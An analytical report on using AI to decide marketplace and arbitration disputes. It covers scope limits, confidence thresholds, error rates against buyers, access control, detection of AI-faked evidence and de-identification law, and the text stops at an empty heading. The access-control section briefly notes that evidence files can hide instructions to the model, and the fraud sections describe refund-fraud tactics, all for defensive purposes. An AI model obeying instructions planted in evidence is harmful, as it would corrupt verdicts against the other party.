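The Rules cover "all two-party disputes" that the AAA administers on its platform. They do not mention construction or set a maximum value. The AAA could therefore admit consumer disputes without changing the Rules. It alone decides whether a case is unsuitable for the platform. The table compares the AAA's limits with ones that a second-hand marketplace could adopt.

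| Limit | The AAA's AI Arbitrator | Do the Rules fix it? | Possible limit for a marketplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of dispute | Two-party commercial and construction cases | Only the number of parties | Faults that the buyer reports within two days of delivery |
| Value | Claims up to $25,000, as of May 2026 | No | Items below a stated price |
| Evidence | Documents only | In effect, since they provide only for written submissions | No case that depends on whether a video is genuine |
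| Role of the AI | Drafts an award for a human to sign | Yes | Decides only above a stated vote margin |
| Consent | Both parties opt in | Yes | Either party can choose a human after the dispute arises |
| Later uses | No use of advisory awards as evidence elsewhere | Yes | Refunds only, with no effect on ratings or accounts |

Parties with a lawyer can write the limits into their contract. *The AI Arbitrator*, an article by the law firm Troutman, describes clauses that allow only two-party disputes below a stated amount. Such a clause would still apply if the AAA later widened the tool's scope. A marketplace user has no comparable way to hold the operator to its original limits.

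A limit on the type of dispute works only if someone sorts the disputes correctly. For VerdictBench, Sun and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, sort each product into one of 25 subcategories. But a product category does not show what went wrong, since a vacuum cleaner can arrive broken, late or not at all. An operator that also uses AI to sort disputes has to measure the sorting errors, because each one can send an excluded dispute to the automated judge.

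The easiest disputes seem a natural place to start using the software, but they may be a poor test of whether it works. Sun and colleagues found disputes over virtual goods and services relatively easy to decide, probably because platform rules often make such goods non-returnable. Sellers won 75.9% of these cases, so a program that always chose the seller would agree with the actual verdicts 75.9% of the time.

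A limit on the value of the claim is the simplest to check. A maximum limits the harm from any one mistake only if the price is all that is at stake, and a seller can lose an account over a cheap item. The AAA's fee is a tenth of a $25,000 claim but many times the price of a used vacuum cleaner, so in practice it also sets a minimum.

Arbitration's "documents only" limit does not transfer well to marketplace disputes. In arbitration, it keeps out cases with live witnesses, and according to the National Law Review, humans are much better suited to judging credibility. Nobody testifies on a marketplace, so the limit would exclude almost nothing there, even though many disputes depend on which party is telling the truth. Excluding every case with a video would be easy to check but drastic. Of the 6,000 disputes in VerdictBench, 2,083 include video, so more than a third of them would go to people.

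### Deciding only the clear cases

Another approach is selective use, in which the software decides a case only when its confidence passes a threshold, and people decide the rest. In *CyberJurors*, the simulated vote is the natural measure of confidence. Sun and colleagues report that the system agreed with the human jury in 87.9% of the cases where it predicted that all 17 votes would go to the seller. They see this as a sign of its potential for real-world deployment.

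Agreement between the simulated jury and the human verdict falls quickly as the vote gets closer. When the simulated vote was 14 to 3 for the seller, agreement was about 67%, a drop of 20.6 percentage points. Sellers won 62.7% of all the test cases, so such a vote predicts the human verdict less than five percentage points better than always guessing that the seller wins. Yet 14 votes are enough for the software to treat the jury as agreed and end the discussion early. An operator that chose its threshold by intuition could easily consider 14 out of 17 a safe majority.

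To set a threshold properly, the operator has to measure, at every vote count, how often the software matches human decision-makers and how many cases it would decide. The operator needs both figures separately for votes in favour of buyers and votes in favour of sellers. A strict threshold gives better verdicts but saves less work, and leaves the hardest cases to people.

In an invented example, an operator receives 1,000 disputes and automates the decision only when the software's votes are unanimous. The votes are unanimous for the seller in 400 cases and for the buyer in 50. They match the human jury's decision in 87.9% of the seller cases, the rate that Sun and colleagues report, and in 90% of the buyer cases.

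| Simulated vote | Human jury would choose the seller | Human jury would choose the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous for the seller (400 cases) | 352 | 48 |
| Unanimous for the buyer (50 cases) | 5 | 45 |

The software matches the human jury in 397 of the 450 cases it decides, or 88%. But it rules against 48 of the 93 buyers the jury would have supported, which is more than half, compared with about 1% of the sellers the jury would have supported. The high overall rate hides this problem because most of the automated cases are easy wins for sellers.

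The real split for *CyberJurors* may be less extreme, but there are reasons to expect an imbalance. It chose the seller in about two-thirds of the test cases. Its 17 jurors also share one model and one set of refund rules, so they may all have missed the same flashing light.

The operator should also compare the software with people on the same cases, because the volunteers' average of 80.3% covers both easy and hard disputes. Volunteers might score above 87.9% on the disputes where the software's verdicts are unanimous. Small samples are another risk. A rate of 87.9% has a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points if it comes from 200 cases, and about 14 if it comes from 20. To check whether its threshold is safe for buyers of used phones, for example, an operator therefore needs hundreds of unanimous verdicts on used-phone disputes.

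After launch, no human jury sees the disputes that the software decides, so the operator can no longer compare the software's verdicts with a jury's. It can fix this by also sending a random share of those disputes to a jury. Without this sample, neither the operator nor an auditor would notice if a software update or a new kind of fraud made the threshold unsafe. Complaints are a poor substitute, since a buyer who has lost a small sum may not bother to complain.

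### What opting in is worth

The AAA asks for consent to the AI Arbitrator in each case. The National Law Review points out that a contract naming only the AAA's ordinary rules does not commit anyone to using it. If the respondent declines, the claimant gets the $2,500 back. If the parties had already agreed to arbitrate with the AAA, the dispute then goes to its ordinary procedure. Consent also benefits the AAA by reducing the risk that the loser will challenge the award, according to the law firm Akin Gump's article *International Arbitration* (2026).

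Leaving is harder than declining at the start, because once both sides have opted in, neither can withdraw alone. The case leaves the platform only if both sides agree, if it involves more than two parties, or if the AAA finds it unsuitable. A party who dislikes the AI's summary of the case can comment on it but cannot withdraw on that ground alone.

This arrangement is reasonable for two companies with lawyers, but consumers usually encounter arbitration as a clause in terms they have not read. The Verge's interviewer raised this with McCormack, describing customers who need a phone contract and feel they are signing away their rights. She replied that people are far more likely to get a hearing and an award in arbitration than in court, and that the AAA requires businesses to file their consumer contracts and meet its due-process standards. Her answer is a serious defence of arbitration,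 but a consumer who accepts arbitration has not necessarily agreed that software should draft or make the decision.

A company could name the AI Arbitrator in its terms of sale. Under the Rules, parties who agree to use the AI Arbitrator also agree to the Rules, but a respondent is asked to agree again once a case begins. It is unclear whether a buyer who accepted such terms at checkout could still refuse, and the AAA reserves to itself the right to interpret the Rules. National law determines whether a court would enforce the clause against a consumer.

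Marketplace operators often hold the payment, so a buyer who refuses the only procedure on offer also gives up the quickest route to a refund. Opting in to an AI verdict is a real choice there only if users make it after the dispute has arisen and can get a human decision at the same price without a much longer wait. The last condition is hard to meet because a human jury can take days to assemble. Many users would accept a less accurate verdict today over a better one next week, and some would be right to. The operator should record how many users choose each route and how buyers and sellers fare under each.

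A free choice of forum can still favour experienced users. A seller with hundreds of sales soon learns which forum suits sellers, but a buyer in a first dispute does not know. *CyberJurors* wrongly rejects buyers more than twice as often as sellers, so a seller with a weak case has good reason to ask for it. The buyer has good reason to refuse, but cannot decide sensibly without knowing the error rates.

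### What else a verdict may be used for

A verdict often has more serious consequences than a lost refund. An operator could use automated verdicts to help rank sellers in search results, score buyers for fraud risk, or decide which accounts to close. Mistakes that are tolerable in a single low-value dispute would then add up.

Suppose that a marketplace bans any seller who loses at least three out of ten disputes. Take a seller who would have won all ten before a human jury, and assume that the software wrongly rules against such sellers 18.5% of the time, the estimated rate for *CyberJurors*. If the errors are independent, the probability of a ban is:

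1 − 0.815¹⁰ − 10(0.185)(0.815⁹) − 45(0.185²)(0.815⁸) ≈ 0.28

More than a quarter of these blameless sellers would lose their accounts. Buyers would do worse, because with an error rate of 41.5%, a buyer with four valid claims has a 55% chance of losing at least two of them, which a fraud-scoring system might well flag as a pattern of false claims. Real errors probably cluster, because the software can make the same mistake each time a seller offers similar goods with similar descriptions. Long runs of undeserved losses would then be more common than in this calculation.

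A fraud score can also influence the next verdict, as the buyer's other open claims did in the eBay dispute over an empty box. If a user's losses in earlier automated decisions count as evidence against them, one wrong verdict makes another wrong verdict more likely.

The precedents in *CyberJurors* could create a similar loop if an operator added the system's own verdicts to the collection, because its mistakes would become rules for later cases. When Sun and colleagues add a past case, the software gives the rules from similar cases to the language model that writes the new ones. Their collection contains only disputes that human juries decided. A scope of use could forbid adding the system's verdicts, and an auditor could check this by tracing each precedent to a human decision.

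The AAA's Rules restrict later uses of an award only when the parties agree at the start that it will be advisory. They then also agree not to cite it as evidence in any other arbitration or court case, and no court may enter it as a judgment unless they agree otherwise. Neither this restriction nor the AAA's promise of confidentiality would stop a company from putting a losing customer on an internal blacklist. A marketplace needs a stricter limit because the same company decides the dispute and ranks the sellers. It could keep a list of every system that reads its verdicts and treat access by an unlisted system as a breach.

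An operator can find new uses for the software as well as for its verdicts. The Resolution Simulator, which the American Arbitration Association (2026) announced in March 2026, applies the AI Arbitrator's reasoning to one party's submissions. Its result therefore reflects only that party's account, and the party can test its case on software that may later draft the award. On a marketplace, large sellers would gain most from such a tool because they have enough disputes to make testing worthwhile.

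### How wide the scope should be

The case for a wide scope is that many people currently get no decision at all. McCormack told The Verge that 92% of Americans cannot afford help with their legal problems. She also pointed out that human judges get a lot wrong, as shown by the number of decisions that higher courts reverse. Tan and co-authors (2025) highlight unmet need in small consumer claims. A buyer who would otherwise write off the loss may reasonably prefer an imperfect verdict to none. McCormack would still leave unsettled questions of law to judges.

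The Victorian Law Reform Commission, an advisory body in the Australian state of Victoria, holds that a person must decide the outcome. Under that rule, *CyberJurors* could organise a file or recommend a winner, but even a unanimous simulated vote could not determine who gets the money. The AI Arbitrator would formally comply, because a human signs every award.

However, a court may examine whether the arbitrator who signed an award actually decided the case. In May 2026 the National Law Review reported that no court had ruled on whether an award from an AI-assisted process was enforceable. The following month, Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* described a Canadian decision that set aside an award because of overreliance on AI. The article also raised the problem of detecting such overreliance in an award without glaring errors. A limit on the AI's role is therefore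 difficult to enforce unless the arbitrator keeps a record of what the software drafted and what the arbitrator changed.

Much of the disagreement is about the cost of a person's time. The AAA's $2,500 fee, which pays for its administration and the human arbitrator, is more than 40 times the $60 card payment in the Kleros test, so the AAA could not offer the same procedure for ordinary consumer disputes without a large subsidy. A marketplace could have a customer service employee confirm each verdict for far less, but an employee with only a few minutes per case might do little more than approve the draft.

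Requiring a person in every case is hard to justify when the sum is small, the operator can easily reverse a mistake, the verdict does not affect anyone's account, and either party can ask for a human. Even then, a system like *CyberJurors* is a weak candidate for making the final decision. When it voted unanimously for the seller, the human jury disagreed in about one in eight cases, and in each of those a buyer would have wrongly lost.

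An operator could avoid that harm by letting the software grant refunds but sending every proposed refusal to a person. Sellers would then pay for the software's mistakes. *CyberJurors* matched the jury in only about 65% of its verdicts for buyers, so the operator would need a strict threshold for granting refunds automatically and should pay for wrongly granted refunds itself. This would also give it a financial reason to measure the software's errors.

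## Control over who can use, query and change the system

A limit on scope is useful only if nobody can secretly bypass it. An employee could run the software on disputes outside its scope, or rewrite its rules so that one side wins more often. Sun and colleagues call for "enforcing access control" but do not say what it should protect. A system like *CyberJurors* has five parts that need protection, and few people need access to all of them.

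| What to protect | Who needs access | What misuse looks like | Suitable control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and code | Engineers; auditors, to read and run them | Someone swaps the model, or uses the system for excluded disputes | A fixed version, with a test on past cases before any change |
| Case files | The two parties, and whoever decides or reviews the case | Staff or jurors copy files in bulk | Access to one case at a time, ending when the case does |
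| Judgment rules and precedents | Many people may read them; very few should edit them | An editor tilts verdicts towards one side | A second person approves each edit, and the operator keeps every old version |
| Trial runs | Developers and auditors | A party rewrites its claim until it wins | A cap on runs per user |
| Logs | Auditors and appeal staff; each party for its own case | Someone deletes the record of a change | Storage that the people who edit the rules cannot alter |

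### Small edits with large effects

Anyone who can edit the eight judgment rules can change the results of future disputes without opening a case file. When Sun and colleagues added the rules to the bare model, its agreement with the human jury rose by 4.6 percentage points, so at least 45 of the 986 validation verdicts changed. On a marketplace with a million disputes a year, a change of that size would affect about 46,000. The operator can detect a biased edit by running the same past cases under the old and new rules and comparing how often each side wins.

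A false precedent is harder to detect. An invented precedent about vacuum cleaners that will not charge would affect only similar disputes, so a test on a random sample might miss it. It could also influence later precedents, so an operator should be able to find every one it influenced.

These controls work against a dishonest employee but do little to restrain the operator itself. On Taobao, the company that runs the dispute process also makes the rules. Yang Lin examines this arrangement as self-regulation in an article summarised in HKU Law's *Yang Lin on Self-Regulatory ODR in China’s e-Commerce Market (Amicus Curiae)* (2025). If an operator changes a rule to please its largest sellers, two of its own managers may approve the edit. An outside auditor would need a copy of the edit history to detect the change.

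Case files are already easy to collect where human juries decide. On the platform behind VerdictBench, everyone who takes part in a case can see the full evidence and the result once the vote is over, so the volunteers who helped Sun and colleagues could supply about 600 case records each. A malicious participant could collect records the same way, and Chinese platforms have millions of registered jurors. Replacing human jurors with software would reduce the number of strangers who see a file, but it would also create a new place to copy files from, where one careless engineer could expose the whole collection.

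Logs are important for AI jurors because running a case again may produce different reasons or even a different winner. To be useful in an appeal, the log has to contain the original output, the model version, the rules and precedents the jurors received, and their votes.

### The public release of CyberJurors

The first page of the *CyberJurors* paper links to the code on GitHub and the cases on Hugging Face, sites where developers share software and data. The conference page repeats the links and lists both as available. Neither the paper nor the conference page mentions a licence, an application step or any forbidden use, so any such terms would have to appear on the hosting sites. A licence could prohibit use in live disputes, and a gated download could require people to identify themselves and accept conditions first, but neither would help much once copies were in circulation.

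An outsider could rebuild most of the system, because the paper contains the prompts, the dataset includes the 3,009 disputes on which the precedents are based, and anyone can pay to use the Google model.

This release doesn't flatly contradict the call for access control, because that call concerns real disputes and Sun and colleagues released a research system. But an operator that adopted the published version unchanged would be restricting access to a system that anyone could copy. For access control to be meaningful, the operator would at least need its own precedents and a live system that outsiders could not query freely.

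The case for openness is strong because it lets outsiders check the system. They can calculate that *CyberJurors* errs more often against buyers, but only because Sun and colleagues published enough figures. They can also criticise individual rules, such as the rule that buyers are at fault if they did not read the listing. With the code and data, another team could count how often the winner changes between runs. Sun and colleagues themselves criticise ECOD, an earlier collection of 6,336 food-delivery disputes, for being closed.

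Openness also creates risks. Someone could run the code on kinds of dispute it hasn't been tested on. Future models may train on the published cases and their verdicts, which would make the test too easy and inflate agreement rates. A party to a dispute could also use a copy to practise. Keeping a fresh set of test cases private would solve the training problem without hiding the rules or the code, but it is harder to stop parties from practising.

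### Rehearsing a case

A party that can run trial cases can submit its claim, read the verdict, change the claim and try again. Some changes would be harmless or even useful. Because *CyberJurors* selects evidence by its written description, a buyer who clearly labelled the video of the flashing light would make a correct verdict more likely. But a seller could also leave out a damaging photograph or try different explanations until one produced a favourable verdict, and the software cannot distinguish these changes from honest improvements.

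Rehearsing a dispute on a copy of the system is cheap once the copy is set up. The full jury used about 62 million tokens on 100 cases, or 620,000 per case. At an assumed price of 10 cents per million tokens, one run would cost about 6 cents. The main expense is building the copy and learning how it reacts, a cost that a large seller can spread over many disputes.

Suppose this work costs $2,000 and raises a party's chance of winning a $30 dispute by five percentage points, an average gain of $1.50 per dispute. A seller would recover the cost after 1,334 disputes, while a buyer with one dispute would spend $2,000 to gain $1.50. A buyer can ask an ordinary chatbot for help at little or no cost, but its advice will not be based on how this system tends to decide.

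Companies already offer sellers a related advantage in chargebacks, where a cardholder asks the bank to reverse a payment. In December 2025 Shopify, which provides software for online shops, gave sellers an optional AI tool that builds their case from order data, according to Shopifreaks' *Shopify updates dispute evidence form with AI tools* (2025). Justt, which sells automated chargeback responses, advertises that its service needs no manual work per case, whether a seller has 50 disputes a month or 500. These tools assemble evidence and do not necessarily let sellers rehearse against the decision-maker, but they spread costs in the same way.

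Access control therefore partly conflicts with transparency. An operator can reasonably publish the rules, which mostly helps newcomers because experienced sellers learn them from past disputes anyway. It can also restrict trial runs, since unlimited trials mostly help experienced sellers, or give each side one preview of the software's analysis and one chance to respond. It cannot completely remove experienced sellers' advantage, because a seller with a thousand disputes a year can learn from a thousand verdicts.

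The operator also has to stop parties from influencing the software directly, because a file submitted as evidence can contain hidden instructions to the model.

### How Chinese platforms sort refund claims

Like sellers, organised refund fraudsters have practice with disputes because they make many claims, and image generators have made their evidence easier to produce. In June 2026, *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce* reported interviews, averaging 48 minutes, with 29 people. Seventeen had experience as merchants and 13 had experience on the platform side, with one person counted in both groups. The merchants sold goods such as fruit, toys, clothes and furniture, mostly on Taobao, Pinduoduo and Douyin. Most of the platform workers handled customer service or after-sales claims, and seven had worked for Pinduoduo.

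The researchers concentrated on "refund only" claims, in which the buyer gets the money back and keeps the goods. These claims avoid the cost of returning cheap or perishable items, but the decision then depends on pictures. Interviewees described fake mould on durians, fake cracks in shoes and a plastic phone case that had supposedly snapped neatly in half. A fruit seller said someone had used one altered photograph to claim compensation from four shops at once.

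Software usually handles a claim first, and an employee takes over if the buyer rejects every solution it offers. An after-sales worker for Taobao said that refund-only claims of up to 20 yuan (about $3) were "basically directly approved" and treated as an internal loss. Larger claims get closer checks, as do claims from accounts with unusually many refunds. A merchant said that a normal account's first few requests go straight through.

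Practice seems to vary. A worker at Dewu, another Chinese marketplace, said that software should not generally handle refund-only claims, because they can indicate abuse. The 20-yuan threshold comes from one participant and may not apply elsewhere. An employee's time can easily cost more than the refund, so the threshold makes economic sense, but fraudsters who know it can keep each claim below it. Fifty claims of 19 yuan would bring in 950 yuan. The check on refund frequency limits this for a single account, but interviewees said that fraudsters register many accounts. An operator therefore has good reason to keep such thresholds confidential, even if it publishes the rules for deciding disputes.

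Merchants found it hard to reverse a refund. The Dewu worker explained that staff approved a claim by default if they could not find a problem with it. A toy seller kept surveillance footage of every shipment to win appeals, and only expensive cases had a realistic chance. The fruit seller earned about one yuan per order, so contesting a claim cost far more than the order was worth. Twelve of the 17 merchants complained that gathering proof was disproportionately expensive. Another merchant said money was very hard to recover once the platform had paid the buyer and closed the case, even if the goods then turned out to have a problem. The toy seller got 50 yuan back after media pressure on the platform.

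Part of the difficulty is that merchants see only a buyer's history with their own shop, while platform workers can see all of the buyer's transactions and a risk profile. Merchants and platform workers suggested giving both sides of a dispute the key evidence and the basis for the decision, with sensitive details removed. This would be better than opening the risk profiles to every merchant, because a merchant could use them to punish honest buyers who complain.

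The study is good evidence of how claims move through these platforms, but not of how common AI-made evidence is, because the researchers deliberately recruited people who had dealt with refund fraud and did not interview buyers. Merchants often could not confirm that a picture was fake, so some of the buyers they suspected were probably honest.

### Checks on fabricated evidence

Access control determines who may submit a file, but an authorised user can still submit a fake one. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, measured how well people and AI models detect fakes in the kinds of disputes marketplaces handle. They collected 200 real photographs of items such as defective products, spoiled food and damaged electronics. GPT-4o wrote a description of each photograph, and six image generators turned the descriptions into 1,200 fakes. The researchers then asked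 136 members of the public and four AI models to tell real from fake.

People correctly judged whether images were real or fake 64.8% of the time. Their accuracy on images from the two best generators was 48.5% and 51.0%, no better than chance. The AI models never classified a real photograph as fake, but on average they detected only 5.9% of the fakes from Gemini 3 Pro Image, the generator whose fakes were hardest to detect.

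A warning from one of these models would therefore be strong evidence that a photograph is fake, but the absence of a warning would mean almost nothing. If 10% of submitted photographs were fakes from the hardest generator, a photograph that passed the check would still have a 9.5% chance of being fake. The models flagged none of the 200 real photographs, but with a sample that small, the true rate of false accusations could still be as high as about 1.5%.

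Adding more AI jurors would not help much, because the four models tended to make the same mistakes even though they came from three different companies. The 17 jurors in *CyberJurors* all run on one model and would probably share even more of their mistakes. People and models made largely different errors, which supports Tan and colleagues' recommendation to combine trained human reviewers with AI screening. All four models date from 2025. Newer models may do better, but newer image generators may also produce more convincing images.

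Edited photographs pose a different problem, since most of the picture is real. A dishonest buyer is more likely to add a crack to a photograph of the actual item than to generate the whole scene. Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, found that leading detectors mostly fail to recognise the edited part and react to a faint trace that common editing software leaves across the entire image. When the researchers removed that trace and kept the edit, even human accuracy fell from 63.8% to 56.2% in a test with 153 people. A detector may score well in the laboratory but miss edits made with different software.

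*Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) reports that an early version of its detector classified 96 of 100 edited marketplace photographs as real. The researchers were mainly interested in fully generated images, so edited ones were outside the detector's intended scope, but an operator could easily overlook this. They also tested heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced the detector. On the early version, no heatmap did better than a random one. On a later version, 12 of 17 beat a random one for edited images and 8 did for generated ones. A seller who receives a heatmap as proof of fraud should ask whether anyone has tested it.

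With provenance data, an operator does not have to guess from a photograph's appearance whether it is genuine. Many phones record the device and time in a photograph's metadata, and platform workers in the refund study check it, but metadata is easy to change. Content Credentials, based on an industry standard called C2PA, add a cryptographic signature to a file's recorded origin and edits so that later tampering can be detected. Tan and colleagues recommend them as a third safeguard, but their experiment did not test them. Many genuine files will have no credentials, so an operator that rejected every unsigned photograph would mostly penalize people with older phones. A signature also cannot show who damaged the goods, and merchants described some fraudsters who damaged them by hand and then took genuine photographs.

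Merchants and platform workers also ask for new video from several angles, which is harder to fake than a still image. A Dewu worker said fraudsters usually cannot produce it, but an electronics seller found that most customers declined to film themselves opening a parcel in real time. Refusal is weak evidence of fraud, because an honest buyer who received mouldy fruit, for example, may already have thrown it away.

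There is little data on how well this check works. *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce* cites an accuracy of 60% for live checks and about 92% for software that looks for inconsistencies between views. Both figures come from research from 2020 and 2021 on deepfake videos, so they are a poor guide to how reliable a video of a vacuum cleaner is in 2026. Fraudsters can also feed prepared footage into a phone in place of the live camera image, according to the paper.

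It is often easier to establish that a picture shows the right item. If both videos in the vacuum cleaner dispute included the serial number, the jurors would at least know that both showed the same machine. The researchers suggest that sellers put unique, tamper-evident marks on packages, and that platforms exchange digital fingerprints of submitted pictures to catch reused photographs. Fingerprints would have exposed the claim against four shops, but they would not catch images newly generated for each claim. A shared fingerprint database would also need its own access controls, and 10 of the 29 interviewees thought privacy rules were an obstacle to creating one.

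For expensive goods, the operator can require the buyer to return the item before it pays the refund. It should still wait to pay until the seller has inspected the parcel, because merchants reported that some buyers sent back counterfeits and others collected the refund, then had the courier redirect the parcel back to themselves.

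## Removing personal data from case files

The evidence that settles a dispute often identifies the people in it. A serial number can prove that both videos show the same vacuum cleaner, but it may also identify whoever registered the warranty. Sun and colleagues removed names, contact details and addresses. This is called de-identification, which means removing or masking details that point to a person. A reader may still be able to work out who the person is.

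### What a dispute file contains

The operator of a live marketplace holds more than a published research case contains, because it also has the delivery and payment records.

| Part of the file | What it can reveal | What a decision-maker may lose without it |
|---|---|---|
| Chat log | Names, phone numbers, when someone is at home | Little, if "buyer" and "seller" replace the names |
| Photographs and video | Rooms, faces, reflections, the view from a window | The defect, or proof that this is the right item |
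| Sound | Voices, including those of other people in the home | The noise of a faulty motor |
| Delivery label | Name, address, phone number | The tracking number that ties the parcel to the order |
| Product listing | The seller's account, if the same text or pictures are still online | The description on which the dispute turns |
| Account records | Purchases, earlier disputes, payment details | Signs of repeated fraud |

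Delivery labels are easy to mask, but the listing is much harder. Jurors have to compare the goods with the seller's description, which was public when the item was for sale and could be traced back to the seller. Rewriting the description would protect the seller but could change the case. For example, replacing "almost brand new" with "lightly used" would change the condition the buyer was promised.

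Under EU law, a picture of a battery indicator can be personal data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, says in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) that information about an object relates to a person if someone uses it to evaluate or treat that person in a particular way. A battery reading of 2% that is used to decide whether a buyer gets a refund is therefore personal data, provided that someone can also identify the buyer. Some objects reveal more than others. For example, a dispute over a second-hand hearing aid probably reveals something about the buyer's health.

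### The VerdictBench procedure

The platform already had some privacy protection, and the 14 volunteers who supplied the cases flagged ones that might still contain sensitive information. Sun and colleagues checked the flagged material by hand, de-identified it and redacted images where they considered it necessary. They dropped any case they could not fix within their compliance rules.

The 2,471 records excluded before publication include duplicates, unusable files and cases removed for privacy. Sun and colleagues do not report how many were removed for privacy, so the filter may have caught hundreds of sensitive cases or hardly any.

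Using volunteers was sensible, since they had already seen the files and nobody else had to open them. But with about 600 cases each and 14 images per case, they had roughly 8,400 images apiece to check, plus several hundred videos, and people miss things at that volume. If just one image in a thousand kept an identifying detail, the published collection would contain about 85 such images. The true rate could be much lower or higher, because nobody measured what the volunteers missed.

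The order of the steps also matters. Sun and colleagues report that they de-identified the data after the quality checks. They had already given the product texts to GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, and generated summaries of images and videos that lacked a description. Product text is usually harmless, but images may not be, and the paper does not name the system that summarised them. An operator that copied this sequence could send unredacted photographs to an outside company before anyone had checked them for faces or addresses.

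The volunteers supplied their cases "within the authorized scope", but Sun and colleagues do not say that the buyers and sellers consented or were told. They call the source publicly available data, although the platform showed the complete evidence to the participants in each case. A buyer who uploads a video of their kitchen to get a refund for a vacuum cleaner might expect 17 strangers to see it, but would hardly expect it to be permanently available for researchers to download.

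The jurors are affected too. Their written reasons are part of the material, and only 14 of the jurors volunteered for the project.

### Whether someone could still identify the parties

Sun and colleagues claim that no privacy risk remains. To support this, they would need a re-identification test, in which outsiders to the project try to identify the people in the cases. They report no such test, so their claim describes what they did to the files without showing how well it worked.

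A case file can still identify someone after names and addresses are removed. An old listing may still be online, or someone may have saved a copy. The item may be rare, such as a hand-painted guitar or a camera with an unusual engraving. A neighbour might recognise a room. The other party to the dispute already has the person's name and address from an old parcel, and can open the file and read the jurors' comments about them.

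The researchers could test inexpensively whether people in the case files can be identified. They could draw 300 cases at random and ask an independent team to identify anyone in them, under an agreement to report only the number of successes and delete everything else. The team should include someone who knows the platform well, such as an experienced trader, who would notice clues that a stranger would miss. If the team identified nobody, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, or 60 cases in the full collection.

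A case file that passes an assessment of re-identification risk may fail a later one. The EDPB warns that re-identification typically becomes more likely as techniques improve and more information becomes available, and it recommends repeating the assessment. An operator can reassess the files on its own servers and withdraw those that fail, but it cannot withdraw copies that other people have downloaded.

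### De-identified, pseudonymous or anonymous

The *CyberJurors* paper uses both "anonymized" and "de-identification" for the same procedure. The legal difference is large because data protection law does not apply to anonymous data. The main personal data laws are the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in the EU and the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 in China.

| Term | Meaning in EU law | Meaning in Chinese law | Does data protection law still apply? |
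|---|---|---|---|
| De-identification | The GDPR does not define it | Nobody can identify the person without additional information | Yes |
| Pseudonymisation | The same idea, but the holder must also keep the additional information separately and protect it | No separate term in the law | Yes for whoever holds the additional information; for others it depends |
| Anonymisation | The person is not, or is no longer, identifiable | Nobody can identify the person, and nobody can restore the data | No |

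The EDPB web page *Anonymisation / pseudonymisation* explains that pseudonymisation reduces the link between data and a person, while anonymisation cuts it. Replacing a buyer's name with "user 4127" and keeping the list that matches numbers to names is pseudonymisation. Destroying the list may not be enough to anonymise the case file, because the photographs in it may still identify the buyer.

The Chinese wording is absolute, whereas the EU standard requires only that the chance of identification be insignificant in practice. The EDPB proposes three criteria for this: No Record Isolation, No Linkage and No Inference. Roughly, nobody should be able to pick out one person's record, connect it to other data about the same person, or deduce something new about them. Data that meets all three criteria can safely be considered anonymous. If it fails one, it needs further analysis but may still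 be anonymous.

A collection of dispute files will have difficulty passing the first two tests. The EDPB notes that attacks tend to succeed against data made up of individual records with many detailed attributes, and a case with a chat log and 14 photographs is a clear example of such a record. Summary statistics, such as the share of disputes that sellers win in each product category, would pass much more easily.

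Under the draft, if the chance of identification is significant for even some of the people in a dataset, the holder must treat the whole dataset as personal data unless it handles the anonymous part separately. One recognisable seller could therefore bring all 6,000 cases within data protection law. The draft also does not count a contract that forbids re-identification as a legal prohibition. Such a contract can support technical measures but cannot replace them, so a licence on a download page could not be the only safeguard for a public release.

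These guidelines do not bind courts, and their text may change. The consultation was open until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). EU law does not automatically govern a Chinese dataset, but it is still a useful standard for a claim as strong as the one about VerdictBench.

### EDPS v SRB

When a pseudonymised file is passed on, the sender can still look up the names but the recipient cannot. In a case about a failed bank, the EU's highest court ruled on whether such data is personal.

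The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that winds up failing banks, dealt with the Spanish bank Banco Popular in 2017. It later invited the bank's former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It collected proof of identity separately from the comments, gave each comment a random code, and sent 1,104 of them to the consulting firm Deloitte. Only the SRB could connect the codes to names. Some commenters complained that nobody had told them about Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, agreed. A lower court sided with the SRB.

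In *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU rejected the EDPS's argument that pseudonymised data is always personal data for everyone. The case concerned pseudonymised comments that the SRB had sent to Deloitte. The comments remained personal data for the SRB because it had the key. They might not be personal data for Deloitte, but only if Deloitte could not reverse the pseudonymisation or identify the people who wrote them by other means, such as comparing the comments with other information.

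The SRB still lost on the main point. When it collected people's data, it had to tell them who might receive it, because the data was certainly personal for the SRB at that time. Whether Deloitte could later identify those people did not affect that duty. The Court set aside the lower court's judgment and sent the case back. In its press release, *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (2025), the Court also stresses that an opinion is necessarily closely linked to the person who holds it. By that reasoning, a juror's explanation of a vote relates to the juror as well as to the parties.

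The judgment interpreted the data protection rules for EU institutions, but the Court interprets those rules and the GDPR the same way where their principles match. For a marketplace, the consequences depend on who receives the files.

Pseudonymised case files are still personal data for a company that runs the AI model on the operator's instructions. The EDPB gives the example of an online retailer that sends customer records to an agency for analysis. Because the agency works on the retailer's behalf, and the retailer can identify the customers, the records are personal data for both. The same seems to apply when a marketplace sends pseudonymised case files to a model supplier.

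An independent research group is different, since it decides what to do with the data. If it cannot identify anyone, the files may be anonymous to it. But Deloitte received short written comments, which the SRB had filtered and stripped of duplicates. Home videos would give a research group far more information that could identify people.

Removing personal data is hardest when case files are published. The Court held that if the holder makes data available to people who have reasonable means of identifying someone, the data becomes personal for those people and, indirectly, for the holder. Anyone can download a public dataset, including a party's neighbour and the other party to the dispute.

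### The amendments are still a proposal

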